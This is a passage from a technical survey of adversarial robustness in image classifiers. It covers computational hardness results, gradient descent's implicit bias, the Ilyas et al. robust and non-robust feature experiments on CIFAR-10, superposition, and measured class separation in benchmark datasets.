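A robust classifier may also be easy to run but hard to find. Bubeck and colleagues prove this for learners that rely on statistical queries. They start from a high-dimensional Gaussian and hide the difference between the classes in a random subspace of a few dimensions. The classes are far apart within that subspace, so a learner that found it could resist large perturbations. But the two distributions there share many of their moments (averages of powers and products of the features) with a Gaussian, so a learner can tell almost nothing about where the subspace is from averages over the data. A simple linear rule separates the classes without finding the subspace, but it is not robust. The proof does not cover nearest-neighbour methods, which do not use statistical queries, but Bubeck and colleagues expect these to fail too.

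A follow-up by Bubeck, Lee, Price and Razenshteyn based the hardness on cryptography. In one class, the input is a 0 followed by the output of a pseudorandom generator, a program whose output no efficient algorithm can distinguish from random bits without a secret key. In the other, it is a 1 followed by truly random bits. The first bit identifies the class, but once an attacker sets it to 0, a classifier has to recognise pseudorandom bits, which it can do efficiently only with the key. Training examples do not reveal the key, so more of them would not help an efficient learner.

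Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan (2019), in *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results*, found that the known efficient classifier in this example withstands only a constant number of changed bits, even with the key. They used error-correcting codes to build a version in which an efficient robust classifier tolerates changes to one eighth of the bits, but no efficient learner can find any useful robust classifier. Their version assumes only that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to invert, and most cryptography depends on them.

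Degwekar and colleagues also proved a converse that counts against this explanation for images. Any task that has an efficient robust classifier but is hard to learn in their sense yields a one-way function. They would find it very surprising if cryptography arose from a natural task such as classifying images. They therefore suggest, as an optimistic reading, that whenever a robust classifier exists for a natural task, there is also an efficient way to learn it that nobody has discovered yet. The argument is suggestive at best. Their definition of "hard" requires one efficient attacker who defeats every efficient learner, so the converse doesn't cover tasks that are hard in a weaker sense. They also count any polynomial running time as efficient, including many that are impractical.

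Computational hardness can also help the defender. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (2019) constructs a classification problem and a classifier for which small adversarial perturbations exist, but an attacker with limited computing power is much less likely to find them.

Computational hardness is unlikely to explain why networks trained on the synthetic faces did not learn a robust rule. Richardson and Weiss fitted the original mixtures to real photographs by stochastic gradient descent, the usual method for training networks. Fitting the same kind of model to sampled faces should therefore be feasible, and a good fit would give a classifier close to the optimal one. For the two noisy faces, it is enough to average the images of each class and draw the boundary halfway between the averages. In both cases the resulting rule would be robust.

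### The solutions that gradient training prefers

Many settings of a network's weights can fit the same training data, but gradient descent tends to reach some kinds of solution more often than others. Researchers call this its implicit bias. Several proofs show that this bias can lead to fragile classifiers in two-layer networks of ReLU units, each of which computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs that sum, or zero if the sum is negative.

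*Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (2022) proved this for training points that are nearly at right angles to one another, so the proof needed fewer training points than input dimensions. That left open whether more data would help. In *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023) removed this limit on training points by requiring only the centres of the data's clusters to be nearly at right angles. The clusters are far apart, so a robust network exists. They proved that once the training loss is low enough, gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps, still converges to a network that is accurate on new data but not robust. Their proof holds for any network width and for very large training sets.

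Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Averaging*, describe what goes wrong. Suppose there are $k$ clusters with centres $\mu_j$ of length $\sqrt d$, all at right angles, and each cluster belongs to one of two classes. Ordinary gradient descent from a small random start learns neurons that respond equally to every cluster in a class:

$$w_+\propto\sum_{j\in J_+}\mu_j,\qquad w_-\propto\sum_{j\in J_-}\mu_j,$$

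where $J_+$ and $J_-$ are the sets of positive and negative clusters. Scale these so that a neuron outputs 1 at each centre of its own class. An attacker who wants to turn a positive input negative can subtract $1/k$ of every positive centre and add $1/k$ of every negative one. If there are $k_+$ positive and $k_-$ negative clusters, the positive neuron's output falls to $1-k_+/k$ and the negative neuron's rises to $k_-/k$. These are equal, so the input is on the boundary.

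The perturbation consists of $k$ steps at right angles, each of length $\sqrt d/k$, so its total length is $\sqrt{d/k}$. A rule that picks the nearest centre would withstand perturbations up to $\sqrt{d/2}$, half the distance between two centres. In a simulation by Li and colleagues, with $d=3{,}072$ and $k=10$, the perturbation's length is 17.5 and the nearest-centre rule's limit is 39.2. The ratio of the limit to the length grows with the number of clusters. As in the Tsipras distribution, the attack combines many small changes, but here an equally accurate classifier can be robust to them.

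More detailed labels remove the problem, but more examples of the same kind don't, at least for the sample sizes that the theorem covers, which extend beyond any polynomial in $d$. Li and colleagues prove that if the training labels identify the cluster as well as the class, gradient descent learns a separate neuron for each cluster, and the resulting network withstands perturbations of order $\sqrt d$. They saw the same tendency in deep networks, where training on all ten classes of MNIST or CIFAR-10 gave more robustness on a two-class version of the task than training on the two-class labels alone.

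Feature averaging could explain why Richardson and Weiss's networks were fragile, since they also combined many components into two classes and trained the networks only on class labels. The theorem doesn't apply directly, because their components are not at right angles and their networks are deeper. Training on component labels would test this explanation, and those labels are available because each image is generated from a known component. Feature averaging would not explain the results on the toy dataset with two noisy faces, where each class has a single cluster.

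The outcome also depends on the architecture. Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, multiply the output of each neuron by a power of the cosine of the angle between its weights and the input. A neuron that averages $K$ centres has a cosine of only $1/\sqrt K$ with each of them, so this change favours neurons that match a single cluster. They prove that a classifier built from such neurons is robust. They do not fully prove that gradient flow finds this classifier, but they support the claim with partial theory and experiments.

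Training can be slow even when it heads towards a robust solution. Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, studied a network of two ReLU neurons trained on two points, at $-1$ and $+1$, for which the most robust boundary is at 0. Gradient descent approaches this boundary, but after $t$ steps the remaining distance is of order $1/\ln t$, so halving the distance requires squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million. Smorodinsky and colleagues prove this rate only for this small network, but they consider it highly improbable that larger networks converge faster.

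Slow convergence need not leave the margin far below the best possible. In their model the boundary lies at roughly $C/\ln(\eta t)$, where $\eta$ is the step size and $C$ depends on the starting weights. With $C=0.5$ and $\eta t=1{,}000$, the boundary is at about 0.07, and the network has 93% of the best possible margin. The networks trained on smiling faces had about 27% of the optimal classifier's mean perturbation size, and such slow convergence would explain that gap only if the starting weights were much worse.

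Theory covers other training regimes less well. *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks* (2026) studies very wide networks whose training behaves like a kernel method, the family that includes RBF SVMs. It describes their robustness after standard training as largely unexplored, and cites a 2025 result by Fu and Wang that prolonged adversarial training makes such networks less robust.

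## CIFAR-10 images relabelled to isolate non-robust features

Researchers cannot calculate the optimal classifier for real photographs, but they can test whether non-robust features carry any information about the label. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) reports the best-known tests, on CIFAR-10 and on a set of larger photographs of animals.

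### How Ilyas and colleagues define a useful feature

In their framework, a feature is any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the distribution. For labels $y=\pm1$, a feature is $\rho$-useful, for some $\rho>0$, if

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\,f(x)\,]\ge\rho.$$

It is $\gamma$-robustly useful, for some $\gamma>0$, if it still predicts the label when an attacker chooses the worst allowed perturbation of every input:

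$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)}y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma.$$

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition for some $\rho$ clearly above zero but fails the second even for $\gamma=0$. It predicts the label on ordinary images, but the attacker can make its correlation with the label negative.

Usefulness in this sense concerns each feature on its own, so it is neither necessary nor sufficient for being indispensable. In the earlier example with $r$ and one independent weak feature $n_1$, the weak feature is useful, but an optimal classifier can ignore it. In the Gaussian example with correlated noise, the second feature isn't useful by itself, yet the optimal rule needs it. (A weighted sum of the two would count as useful, since any function of the image can be a feature.)

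Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, calls the definition of non-robust features vacuous. Every robust feature has a non-robust counterpart that agrees with it on all the data and differs only where no data occur, like the tilted boundary on the line segment. Every distribution therefore has non-robust features by this definition, so the interesting claims have to come from the experiments.

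### A training set rebuilt from robust features

The first experiment tried to strip the non-robust features out of CIFAR-10. Ilyas and colleagues adversarially trained a network against $\ell_2$ perturbations of size 0.5. They used the outputs $g(x)$ of its last hidden layer as a stand-in for the robust features. For every training image $x$, they took another training image at random and adjusted its pixels in 1,000 steps of gradient descent to bring its $g$ as close as possible to that of $x$:

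$$\min_{x_r}\|g(x_r)-g(x)\|_2.$$

They gave the resulting image the label of $x$. The starting image is unrelated to $x$, so anything the adjustment left unchanged should be unrelated to the new label. They then trained a new network on the rebuilt images in the ordinary way and tested it on the original test images. As a control, they rebuilt the training set using a standard network instead of the adversarially trained one.

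| Training method and data | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy, $\ell_2$ budget 0.25 | Robust accuracy, $\ell_2$ budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Standard, images rebuilt with the robust network | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Standard, images rebuilt with the standard network | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

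Ordinary training can therefore produce some robustness if the data change. Standard accuracy fell from 95.3% to 85.4%, but much of that fall probably comes from rebuilding the images rather than from removing non-robust features. Training on the control set, which keeps those features, also lowered accuracy by 7.6 points.

Later tests found less robustness. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, attacked similar networks with AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks. Robust accuracy was about 19% against an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5 and 12% against an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 4/255. Without random flips and crops during training, the figures were 8% and 4%. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, measured 2.0% robust accuracy at 8/255, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training. They conclude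 that the rebuilt images still contain non-robust features. If so, even a network's accuracy on such a set does not cleanly measure what robust features can do alone.

### Perturbed images with the wrong labels

In the second experiment, the useful signal comes from the perturbations. Ilyas and colleagues perturbed each training image until a standard network misclassified it as a target class, then relabelled it as that class. For example, a photograph of a dog that the network now classified as a frog was labelled "frog". The perturbations had an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5, which is about 2 of the 255 brightness steps per colour value when spread evenly over the image. They then trained a new network on the relabelled images and tested it on unaltered images with their true labels. In one version they picked the target class at random. In the other they always used the next class in the list,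 so every training label looks wrong to a person.

| Training data | CIFAR-10 test accuracy | Restricted ImageNet test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, random target label | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, next class as label | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Restricted ImageNet has nine classes of animals, so guessing would score about 10% on either dataset. The 43.7% accuracy in the next-class experiment is stronger evidence than it looks, because a network that learned to recognise dogs by their shape would call them frogs and score zero on the true labels. The new network chose the next class for only 16.2% of test images. When Ilyas and colleagues built the perturbations with an adversarially trained network instead, the pattern reversed, with 5.8% accuracy on the true labels and 65.5% on the next-class labels.

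In the random-label version, the attack can make robust features weakly correlated with the assigned labels, a problem Goh (2019) investigated in *Robust Feature Leakage*. Suppose a robust feature is $+1$ for cats and $-1$ for dogs, and the attack can move it by 0.1 towards the assigned label. Among images labelled "cat", half are cats at 1.1 and half are dogs at $-0.9$, so the average is 0.1. Among those labelled "dog", the average is $-0.1$. A network could learn this weak correlation and then use the robust feature to classify new cats and dogs perfectly. Goh attributes at least 23.5 points of the 88% accuracy to robust features. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) reply in *Discussion and Author Responses* that the next-class version prevents this. If cats are relabelled "dog" and dogs "cat", the feature is 0.9 for every image labelled "dog", so it is strongly correlated with the wrong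 class.

The same version also answers an objection to the definition. In *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, Goh (2019) points out that a feature can be useful and non-robust because it mixes a useful robust part with a useless fragile one. For example, let $r=\pm1$ always match the label, and let a coin toss set $u=\pm0.01$. The sum $r+100u$ predicts the label, and an attacker who can change $u$ by 0.02 can reverse it on average, but all its predictive power comes from $r$. Training on relabelled data would fail with such a feature, because the attack changes only $u$ and leaves $r$ tied to the wrong class. Since training succeeded on the photographs, their fragile patterns must themselves predict the label.

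Eric Wallace suggested in the same discussion that the new network simply copies the old one. Engstrom and colleagues agree that it copies features, but copying them would not help the network classify new images if the features did not generalise.

### Useful features that an optimal classifier can do without

The relabelling experiment is good evidence that non-robust features in CIFAR-10 generalise, so training only for accuracy doesn't penalise a classifier for using them, and using them may improve its accuracy. The experiment doesn't show that a Bayes-optimal classifier needs them, because robust features might carry the same information.

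The experiment would succeed even if non-robust features only duplicated information in the robust ones. In the earlier example, a robust feature $r$ matches the label 90% of the time and a non-robust feature $n_1$ always equals $0.01\,r$, so $n_1$ adds no information to $r$. If a standard classifier uses $n_1$, we can perturb every input until the classifier gives the wrong label, then adopt that label. In the new training set, $n_1$ always matches the label and $r$ disagrees with it 90% of the time. A learner that picks the more predictive feature will therefore choose $n_1$ and score 90% on the original distribution, which is the best possible accuracy.

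Ilyas and colleagues give examples of both possibilities. One is a pair of Gaussian classes that a learner fits by maximum likelihood. Robust training leaves the means alone but replaces the variance $\sigma^2$ of each direction by

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{2}+\frac1\lambda+\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{\lambda}+\frac{\sigma^4}{4}},$$

where $\lambda$ falls as the attacker's budget grows. With $\lambda=10$, variances of 1 and 0.01 become about 1.19 and 0.14. The learner now treats the second direction as much noisier than it is and relies on it less, which lowers standard accuracy. Their other example has two features and classes that a boundary can separate perfectly and robustly. Standard training still tilts the boundary to use the fragile feature, and robust training removes the tilt at no cost in accuracy. Nothing in the relabelling results indicates which example CIFAR-10 resembles.

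### Adversarial examples without useful features

Nakkiran showed that an attack need not use predictive features at all. He trained ten extra networks $f_i$ on CIFAR-10 and looked for perturbations that made the attacked network $f$ answer the target $t$ while the others kept the true label $y$, by minimising

$$L(f,x,t)+\tfrac1{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}L(f_i,x,y).$$

The attack still fooled $f$ about 99% of the time, but it hardly worked on newly trained networks. He then used this attack to repeat the next-class relabelling experiment.

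| Attack used for relabelling | Success on a new network | Accuracy on true labels | Accuracy on next-class labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_\infty$, standard | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| $\ell_\infty$, non-transferring | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| $\ell_2$, standard | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| $\ell_2$, non-transferring | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

With non-transferring perturbations, the new network learned only the visible content and gave the shifted labels. The standard $\ell_\infty$ attack also led to more next-class answers than true ones, whereas Ilyas and colleagues found the opposite with a smaller $\ell_2$ budget. Whether a network appears to rely more on non-robust features than on visible content therefore depends on the attack used to build its training set.

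Nakkiran also built a dataset of all-black and all-white images with slight pixel noise and 10% of the labels flipped. A linear rule withstands $\ell_\infty$ perturbations of 0.9 and is as accurate as the label noise allows. He trained a network on 10,000 of these images until it had memorised the flipped labels, and it then changed its prediction on almost every test image under a perturbation of 0.01. The same network was still robust after a single pass through the data, so overfitting caused the vulnerability.

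Engstrom and colleagues accept both results. They say they never meant that all adversarial examples come from useful features, or that the dataset alone is responsible. Their thesis is that fixing flaws in models will not remove adversarial examples as long as models also learn useful non-robust features. This does not imply a population trade-off. If the non-robust features are redundant, a training method that discourages their use would give robustness without losing accuracy.

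Crawford and colleagues tried to measure how often attacks work in each way. They compared the outputs of four other networks, trained identically from different random starts, on the original and the altered image. They called the alteration a bug of the attacked network if those outputs barely changed. On CIFAR-10, weak attacks often relied on bugs, while stronger ones mostly changed features that the networks shared. Ordinary adversarial images kept their target label 95% of the time after random crops, rotations and similar changes, whereas 86% of the non-transferring ones went back to the true label. But agreement among identically trained networks is only indirect evidence about the data, because networks that share a training method can also share its faults, which the optimal classifier need not have.

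### The same features under other training methods

The relabelling experiment trained networks on labelled images (supervised learning). Li and colleagues asked whether the features would also help networks that train without labels. They built CIFAR-10 sets from robust or non-robust features, much as in the first experiment, and trained networks on them in three ways: recognising altered copies of the same image (contrastive learning), filling in hidden patches, and removing added noise (a diffusion model). They then fitted a linear classifier to each network's internal representation and divided its accuracy by the accuracy reached after training on ordinary images.

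The lowest ratio across all four methods was 0.79 for robust features and 0.31 for non-robust features, even though the non-robust features worked well under supervised learning. Non-robust features taken from a contrastive network did not transfer well to other methods either. In one test, they gave 60% accuracy with contrastive learning, 19% with supervised learning, and 10% and 14% with the remaining two methods.

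Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to a training method and not "real" features. Their results suggest that reliance on these features depends on the learner, but don't show that a Bayes-optimal classifier could do without them. Such a classifier would use any pattern that changes the most probable label, whether or not it helps a diffusion model. Contrastive learning also trains a network to ignore small changes such as crops and colour shifts, so it would probably miss some fragile patterns even if they were informative.

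Supervised learning also finds such features in medical images. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) applies the relabelling procedure to five medical datasets, with images shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. Like the original experiment, it tests whether non-robust features alone can predict labels better than chance. Neither experiment tests whether they add anything to robust features.

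### Superposition

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, propose that the fragility comes from how networks store features. A layer with $m$ units can represent more than $m$ features, which is called superposition, if each feature is a direction in activation space and few are active at once. The directions can't all be at right angles, so activating one feature slightly activates others. Networks learn to suppress this interference on ordinary inputs, where it is small, but an attacker can make many small contributions add up.

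If 100 features of unit length share 20 dimensions, the typical overlap between two of them is at least about 0.2. As a rough estimate, suppose every overlap is 0.2. An $\ell_\infty$ attacker who can change each input feature by 0.1 can then shift the reading of one feature by $0.1\times(1+99\times0.2)\approx2.1$, compared with 0.1 if the features did not overlap. An $\ell_2$ attacker limited to a total change of 0.1 can shift it by only $0.1\sqrt{1+99\times0.04}\approx0.22$.

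Gorton and Lewis tested the idea on small networks that compress 100 features into 20 units and reconstruct them. They controlled superposition by changing how often each feature is active. Vulnerability to $\ell_2$ attacks rose with superposition, apart from a dip where the network arranged features in opposite pairs. In the other direction, adversarial training reduced superposition.

For image networks, the researchers could measure superposition only indirectly, using sparse autoencoders, which approximate a layer's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. The autoencoders reconstructed the activations of adversarially trained ResNet18 networks more accurately than those of standard ones, which the researchers take as a sign of less superposition. A multi-step attack raised the average number of active features in the last stage from 126 to 351. Since the researchers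 could not change superposition directly in these networks, they do not claim to know how much of the vulnerability it causes. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) similarly concludes from toy models and vision transformers that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, but nobody has shown that it is necessary.

This account is closer to that of Ilyas and colleagues than the papers' titles suggest, because Gorton and Lewis explain the relabelling result by saying that the perturbations contain interfering combinations of useful features. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, links the two accounts more directly. He gave the toy network 30 strong features and 70 weak ones, and the adversarially trained version dropped exactly the 70 weak ones at every level of sparsity he tried. But the network's task was to reproduce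 every feature, so no feature could replace another. In classification, a robust feature may already provide the information that a dropped one would have added.

Gorton and Lewis suggest that if superposition is the main cause, there is a "fundamental and unavoidable trade-off", because a network that gives it up loses capacity. That would limit networks of a given size. More data would not remove the limit, but a larger network might. The Bayes-optimal classifier has no fixed number of units, so the argument does not establish a population trade-off.

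### How to test whether non-robust features are indispensable

The missing experiment would measure how much the rest of the image improves accuracy when a classifier is given the robust features. One way is to train a robust representation $R(x)$, then train one classifier on $R(x)$ alone and another on both $R(x)$ and the full image. If the second classifier stays more accurate on unaltered test images as the training sets and networks grow, non-robust features are probably necessary for optimal accuracy.

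The comparison has to use accuracy, because a feature can add information about the label without making predictions more accurate. With a single independent $n_1$, for example, learning $n_1$ after $r$ reduces the uncertainty about the label from 0.47 to 0.36 bits but does not raise accuracy.

Some existing results come close to this design. *Distilling Robust and Non-Robust Features in Adversarial Examples by Information Bottleneck* (2022) splits a network's internal features by how much noise they tolerate and measures the accuracy of each part separately, which doesn't show how much the two parts overlap. In the two-part network of Wang and colleagues, adding the non-robust representation to the robust one raised CIFAR-10 accuracy by about four percentage points. This gain would be direct evidence that non-robust features are indispensable if the robust representation contained everything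 that robust features can offer, which nobody has shown.

The 2025 and 2026 studies above do not make this measurement either. Liu asks how to replace useful non-robust features with robust ones without losing accuracy. *Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies unaltered test images that a robust model classifies correctly and a standard model gets wrong, so non-robust features can mislead without any attack. Such images exist even where the features are indispensable. In the example with two weak features, both weak features are wrong and $r$ is right for 3.6% of inputs, while both are right and $r$ is wrong for 6.4%. The optimal classifier uses the weak features because they give a net gain of 2.8 points, so a test has to count both kinds of disagreement.

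A real test will overestimate the gain from non-robust features if adversarial training misses some robust features, because the second classifier will recover those from the image. It will underestimate the gain if $R(x)$ contains non-robust information. For example, $r+0.001\,n$, where $n$ is a small non-robust feature, is robust for most purposes, but a powerful classifier could read $n$ from its last digits. Adding noise to $R(x)$ would limit this. Running the whole procedure on the symmetric synthetic faces would help check it, because their optimal classifier is robust and the true gain should be close to zero.

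## How far apart the classes lie in real image datasets

One can also study image data without identifying features, by measuring the distances between images of different classes. If these distances are always more than $2\varepsilon$, there is no population trade-off, and non-robust features are unnecessary, however well they generalise.

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured these distances in MNIST, CIFAR-10, Restricted ImageNet and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. For every training and test image, they found the nearest training image with a different label, using $\ell_\infty$ distance.

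| | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest distance, training to training | 0.094 | 0.212 | 0.180 | 0.737 |
| Smallest distance, test to training | 0.110 | 0.220 | 0.224 | 0.812 |
| Usual attack size $\varepsilon$ | 0.031 | 0.031 | 0.005 | 0.1 |

All of these distances exceed $2\varepsilon$. The tightest case is SVHN, where the smallest distance is 0.094 and the threshold is 0.062.

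Yang and colleagues excluded a few images when calculating the figures for SVHN and Restricted ImageNet. They removed three of the 73,257 SVHN training examples: both copies of an image labeled once as 1 and once as 5, and a very noisy image that looks mislabeled. In Restricted ImageNet, they ignored three photographs that each appear twice, once labeled as a cat and once as a dog, and two noisy images. With the duplicates included, the smallest distance in both datasets would be zero. Removing the duplicates discards the most direct evidence of overlap in the data, but there are so few that they would lower the best possible accuracy on these images by less than 0.01 percentage points.

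### A classifier built from distances

Yang and colleagues prove that separation is enough for a perfect classifier. Let $\mathcal{X}^{(i)}$ be the support of class $i$, meaning the set of all inputs of that class that can occur, and suppose that any two supports are at least $2r$ apart. The classifier gives each input the class whose support is nearest. Take an input $x$ of class $y$ and an altered copy $x'$ with $\|x'-x\|\le r$. For every other class $j$,

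$$\mathrm{dist}(x',\mathcal{X}^{(y)})\le\|x'-x\|\le r,$$

$$\mathrm{dist}(x',\mathcal{X}^{(j)})\ge\mathrm{dist}(x,\mathcal{X}^{(j)})-\|x'-x\|\ge 2r-r=r.$$

The support of $y$ is therefore at least as near to $x'$ as any other class's support, and the classifier still predicts $y$. (A tie is possible only if the perturbation has size exactly $r$ and another class lies exactly $2r$ away.) Standard and robust accuracy are both 100%.

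This is essentially the nearest-point rule of Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri. Yang and colleagues add that the rule comes from a smooth function. The score for each class is the distance from the input to that class's support, divided by $r$. Before any perturbation, the true class scores 0 and every other class scores at least 2, and a perturbation of size $r$ changes each score by at most 1. A network could therefore be both robust and accurate if its outputs changed slowly near the data.

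Trained networks fall well short of this. On CIFAR-10, Yang and colleagues measured how fast a network's outputs can change within the attack radius. The average rate was 426 after standard training and 26 after adversarial training. The adversarially trained network classified 99.8% of unaltered training images correctly but only 83.5% of test images. Under attack, the figures were about 93% and 43.5%. Yang and colleagues attribute these gaps to the training methods, and they narrowed some of them with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. On SVHN, dropout raised the standard accuracy of one network trained with TRADES from 91.9% to 94.1% and its robust accuracy from 54.4% to 62.4%. MNIST at $\varepsilon=0.1$ showed no visible trade-off between accuracy and robustness, even without dropout. The best TRADES network had 99.6% standard and 98.7% robust accuracy,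 compared with 99.5% standard accuracy for ordinary training.

They conclude from the distances and the theorem that the trade-off in image classification is "not intrinsic". They set aside the Tsipras distribution for two reasons. Its classes are not separated, because the first feature is sometimes wrong and the Gaussian features can take any value. The theorem about it also requires an attack at least twice as large as the mean of a weak feature, whereas usual attacks on images are much smaller than the measured separation between classes.

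### Samples that look separated

The theorem concerns the distance between the supports of the classes, but the measurements are of distances between samples. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their results therefore do not imply perfect accuracy and robustness on the whole distribution. The supports might come close in the limit of infinite data, but if so, the close images are too rare to appear in the test sets. Yang and colleagues still expect high accuracy and robustness to be possible on those test sets, and on the whole distribution if we assume that the data represent the supports well.

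The argument depends mostly on that assumption. Two CIFAR-10 images are close in $\ell_\infty$ distance only if all 3,072 of their pixel values are close, which rarely happens by chance. A finite sample can therefore look well separated even if the classes' supports overlap.

Yang and colleagues show this in the appendix of the same paper, where they assigned the labels at random and remeasured the distances between training images.

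| Dataset | Threshold $2\varepsilon$ | Smallest distance, true labels | Smallest distance, random labels | Average distance, true labels | Average distance, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.231 | 0.990 | 0.902 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.125 | 0.479 | 0.476 |
| SVHN | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.012 | 0.264 | 0.259 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.01 | 0.180 | 0.000 | 0.492 | 0.485 |

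With random labels, all classes have the same distribution, so no classifier can do better than guessing on new images. MNIST and CIFAR-10 with random labels still pass the separation test, even though the class supports are identical. Passing the test therefore can't show that the supports are separate.

Yang and colleagues ran the experiment to show that the true classes are farther apart than arbitrary groups of images. The smallest distances support this. In the CIFAR-10 training set, any two images closer than 0.212 have the same label, which random labelling would not produce. But this concerns only the few closest pairs, some of which may be near-copies of one photograph. The average distance from an image to the nearest one with a different label is hardly larger with the true labels than with random ones. With ten random classes, about nine in ten of the other images have a different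 label, so the nearest of these is usually the nearest image of any kind. A typical CIFAR-10 image therefore has images of other classes almost as close to it as its nearest neighbour.

The Tsipras distribution would also pass the same test. Suppose someone draws 50,000 examples from it, as many as CIFAR-10 has for training, with $d=10{,}000$ and $\eta=0.03$. Two examples are close only if they differ little in all 10,000 weak features, and the difference in each feature has a standard deviation of $\sqrt2$. Among the 625 million pairs with opposite labels, the smallest distance is about 4.4, more than 70 times the attack size of 0.06. For CIFAR-10 the corresponding ratio is 7. A given pair lies within $2\varepsilon=0.12$ with probability roughly $10^{-11{,}700}$, so nobody could ever collect a sample that contained such a pair. Yet the supports of the two classes overlap, and robustness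 lowers standard accuracy by about five points.

This also weakens the second reason for setting the Tsipras distribution aside. The theorem about that distribution compares the size of the attack with $\eta$, the mean of a weak feature, and nearest-neighbour distances don't estimate $\eta$. Half the smallest distance in the imagined sample is 2.2, while $\eta$ is 0.03. The first reason describes the distribution correctly, but the question is whether real photographs differ from it in this respect.

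Yang and colleagues also trained networks with access to the test images and reached at least 99.9% robust accuracy on the MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10 test sets. Ordinary network architectures can therefore represent a classifier that is accurate and robust on nearly all of those images. This doesn't show that the classifier would be accurate or robust on other images, because a network can memorise the labels of any fixed set whose images lie far enough apart.

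The way people collect benchmark images also affects how far apart the classes lie. To build CIFAR-10, researchers searched the internet for each class name, shrank the pictures and asked people to filter out mislabelled ones, which probably removed many ambiguous images. Yang and colleagues call standard datasets "quite clean" and warn that curated benchmarks may give a false sense of security about harder tasks.

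### Errors that close pairs force

A single close pair of images from different classes rules out perfect robust accuracy, but it may force only one error. Bhagoji and colleagues calculate how many errors all such pairs force together. Suppose a cat image and a dog image are at most $2\varepsilon$ apart. The attacker can move both to the midpoint, where any label is wrong for one of them. If a sample of $k$ images per class contains $M$ such pairs, with no image in more than one pair, every classifier makes at least $M$ errors on the $2k$ images under attack.

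The pairs must not share images, because a single error can account for several close pairs. If one dog image is within reach of five cat images, there are five close pairs, but a classifier can misclassify the dog and get all five cats right. A classical theorem on graphs shows that the largest possible $M$ equals the smallest number of images that must be removed to leave no close pairs. If a classifier's errors are limited to those images, it can correctly label everything within $\varepsilon$ of each remaining image, because no remaining positive image is within reach of a remaining negative one. The lowest possible robust error on the sample is therefore exactly $M/2k$.

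For a whole distribution, a joint distribution $\pi$ of one positive input $X_+$ and one negative input $X_-$ takes the place of the list of pairs. When the two classes are equally common, the lowest robust error of any classifier is

$$\tfrac12\max_\pi\Pr_\pi\big[\|X_+-X_-\|\le2\varepsilon\big],$$

where $\pi$ may link the inputs in any way as long as each class keeps its own distribution. At $\varepsilon=0$ this is the Bayes error, which is the error of the Bayes-optimal classifier. Finding the best $\pi$ is a problem in optimal transport, the theory of moving one distribution onto another at the lowest cost. Here a pair costs 1 if the attacker cannot make its members identical and 0 otherwise. Pydi and Jog (2019), in *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings*, gave a shorter proof of this characterisation. Dohmatob (2020), in *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for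 Adversarial Robustness*, derived similar formulas and stressed that the bounds depend on the geometry of the classes and do not require a classifier to make errors on unaltered inputs.

Bhagoji and colleagues applied the method to 2,000 training images from each of classes 3 and 7 in each dataset. For $\ell_\infty$ attacks on the two MNIST digits, the lowest possible robust error was almost always zero until the budget reached 0.5, when an attacker can turn any image the same uniform grey. For the two CIFAR-10 classes, it became positive only above 0.2, more than six times the usual attack size. For $\ell_2$ attacks, adversarially trained networks did worse than the optimum, and training stopped converging at a budget of 3.8 on MNIST and 1.5 on CIFAR-10. In *Lower Bounds on Cross-Entropy Loss in the Presence of Test-time Adversaries*, Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues (2021) extended the bounds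 to the loss that networks usually minimise in training, and again found a gap between trained networks and the optimum at larger budgets.

With more than two classes, looking only at pairs of images may not be enough to find the best possible accuracy under attack. Suppose three equally common images belong to three different classes, and the attacker can make any two of them identical but not all three. A classifier that chooses at random between the two possible labels is right half the time. If the attacker can make all three identical, no classifier is right more than a third of the time. Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker*, account for this with a linear program that has one constraint for every group of images the attacker can make identical. On CIFAR-10 at an $\ell_2$ budget of 3, they found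 about 3 million groups of three and 10 million groups of four, but adding these constraints did not change the bound from pairs alone.

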